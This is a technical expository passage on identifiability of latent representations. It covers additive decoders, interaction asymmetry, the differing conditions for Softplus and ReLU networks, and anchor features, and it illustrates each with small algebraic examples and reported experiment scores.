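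The result can fail with only three outputs. Suppose they are $u_1$, $u_2$ and $u_1^2-u_2^2$. Substituting $u_1 = 2w_1+w_2$ and $u_2 = w_1+2w_2$ turns the third output into $3w_1^2-3w_2^2$, so the decoder is still additive although $w$ mixes the true inputs. Adding a fourth output $u_1^2+u_2^2$ prevents this, because the substitution gives it the term $8w_1w_2$, which is not additive. A standard Gaussian prior would also rule out this substitution, but the theorem does not use a prior.

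Under the theorem, each block is recovered up to an invertible transformation, and each learned component equals a true one up to a constant. Each component's variance is therefore correct, even if the transformation stretches or bends its curve.

Lachapelle and colleagues tested the theory on images of two moving balls. The training images never showed both balls in the upper half. On a scale where 100 means a perfect match with the true positions, an additive decoder scored 91.5 and an unrestricted one 70.6, although both reconstructed the images well. On images with both balls in the upper half, the additive decoder scored 89.5 and the unrestricted one 73.7. An additive decoder cannot represent one ball hiding another, so the researchers left such images out of the two-dimensional movement experiments.

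The theorem requires decoders with continuous second derivatives, so it can apply to Softplus networks but not to ReLU networks. The two activations that Märtens and Yau compared therefore fall under different identifiability theorems, with different conditions on the prior and the form of the decoder.

*Interaction Asymmetry* (Brady, von Kügelgen et al., 2024) extends the additive result to decoders that may also contain products of two latent inputs from different blocks. The extension requires the parts of each block to interact in a more complex way than the blocks do with each other. When each block is a single input, this means that for each input, at every point, at least one output must have a nonzero third derivative with respect to that input. This condition rules out $z_1z_2$ as the only output, which the rotation example shows is necessary. An output such as $z_1^3$ helps because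 after a rotation it contains terms like $u_1^2u_2$, which the model does not allow.

To apply the idea to images, Brady and colleagues penalised both interactions between blocks and the amount of information in the latent inputs. On simple images with several objects, the two penalties together raised a score for separating the objects from 80.5 to 93.6 out of 100. The score was 92.6 with only the information penalty and 82.8 with only the interaction penalty, so most of the gain came from the information penalty.

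### Monotone decoders and anchor features

Märtens and Yau remark that monotone networks could in principle make their entire model identifiable, but would considerably restrict its flexibility. Requiring every gene's expression to rise with $z$ under both stimulants rules out reversing $z$ for one stimulant only. It also excludes gene B, which rises under one stimulant and falls under the other, and any gene whose expression peaks in the middle of the response. It would even exclude both features in their paper's opening illustration, which follow $e^{-z^2}$ and $\sin z$ on $[-2,2]$.

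With two latent inputs, monotonicity alone may not fix the axes. The outputs $z_1+z_2$ and $z_1+2z_2$ rise with both inputs, and still do after the axes are rotated by 10 degrees. For the first output, this rotation changes the variance shares of the two main effects from 50 per cent each to 67 and 33 per cent.

An output that depends on $z_1$ alone would rule out this rotation, because after the rotation it would depend on both inputs. *Nonlinear multi-study sparse factor analysis* (2026) calls such outputs anchor features and proves that the correlations between outputs determine which features are anchors and how many latent inputs there are. A gene can be an anchor even if its curve is not monotone, but the approach requires data that contain anchors.
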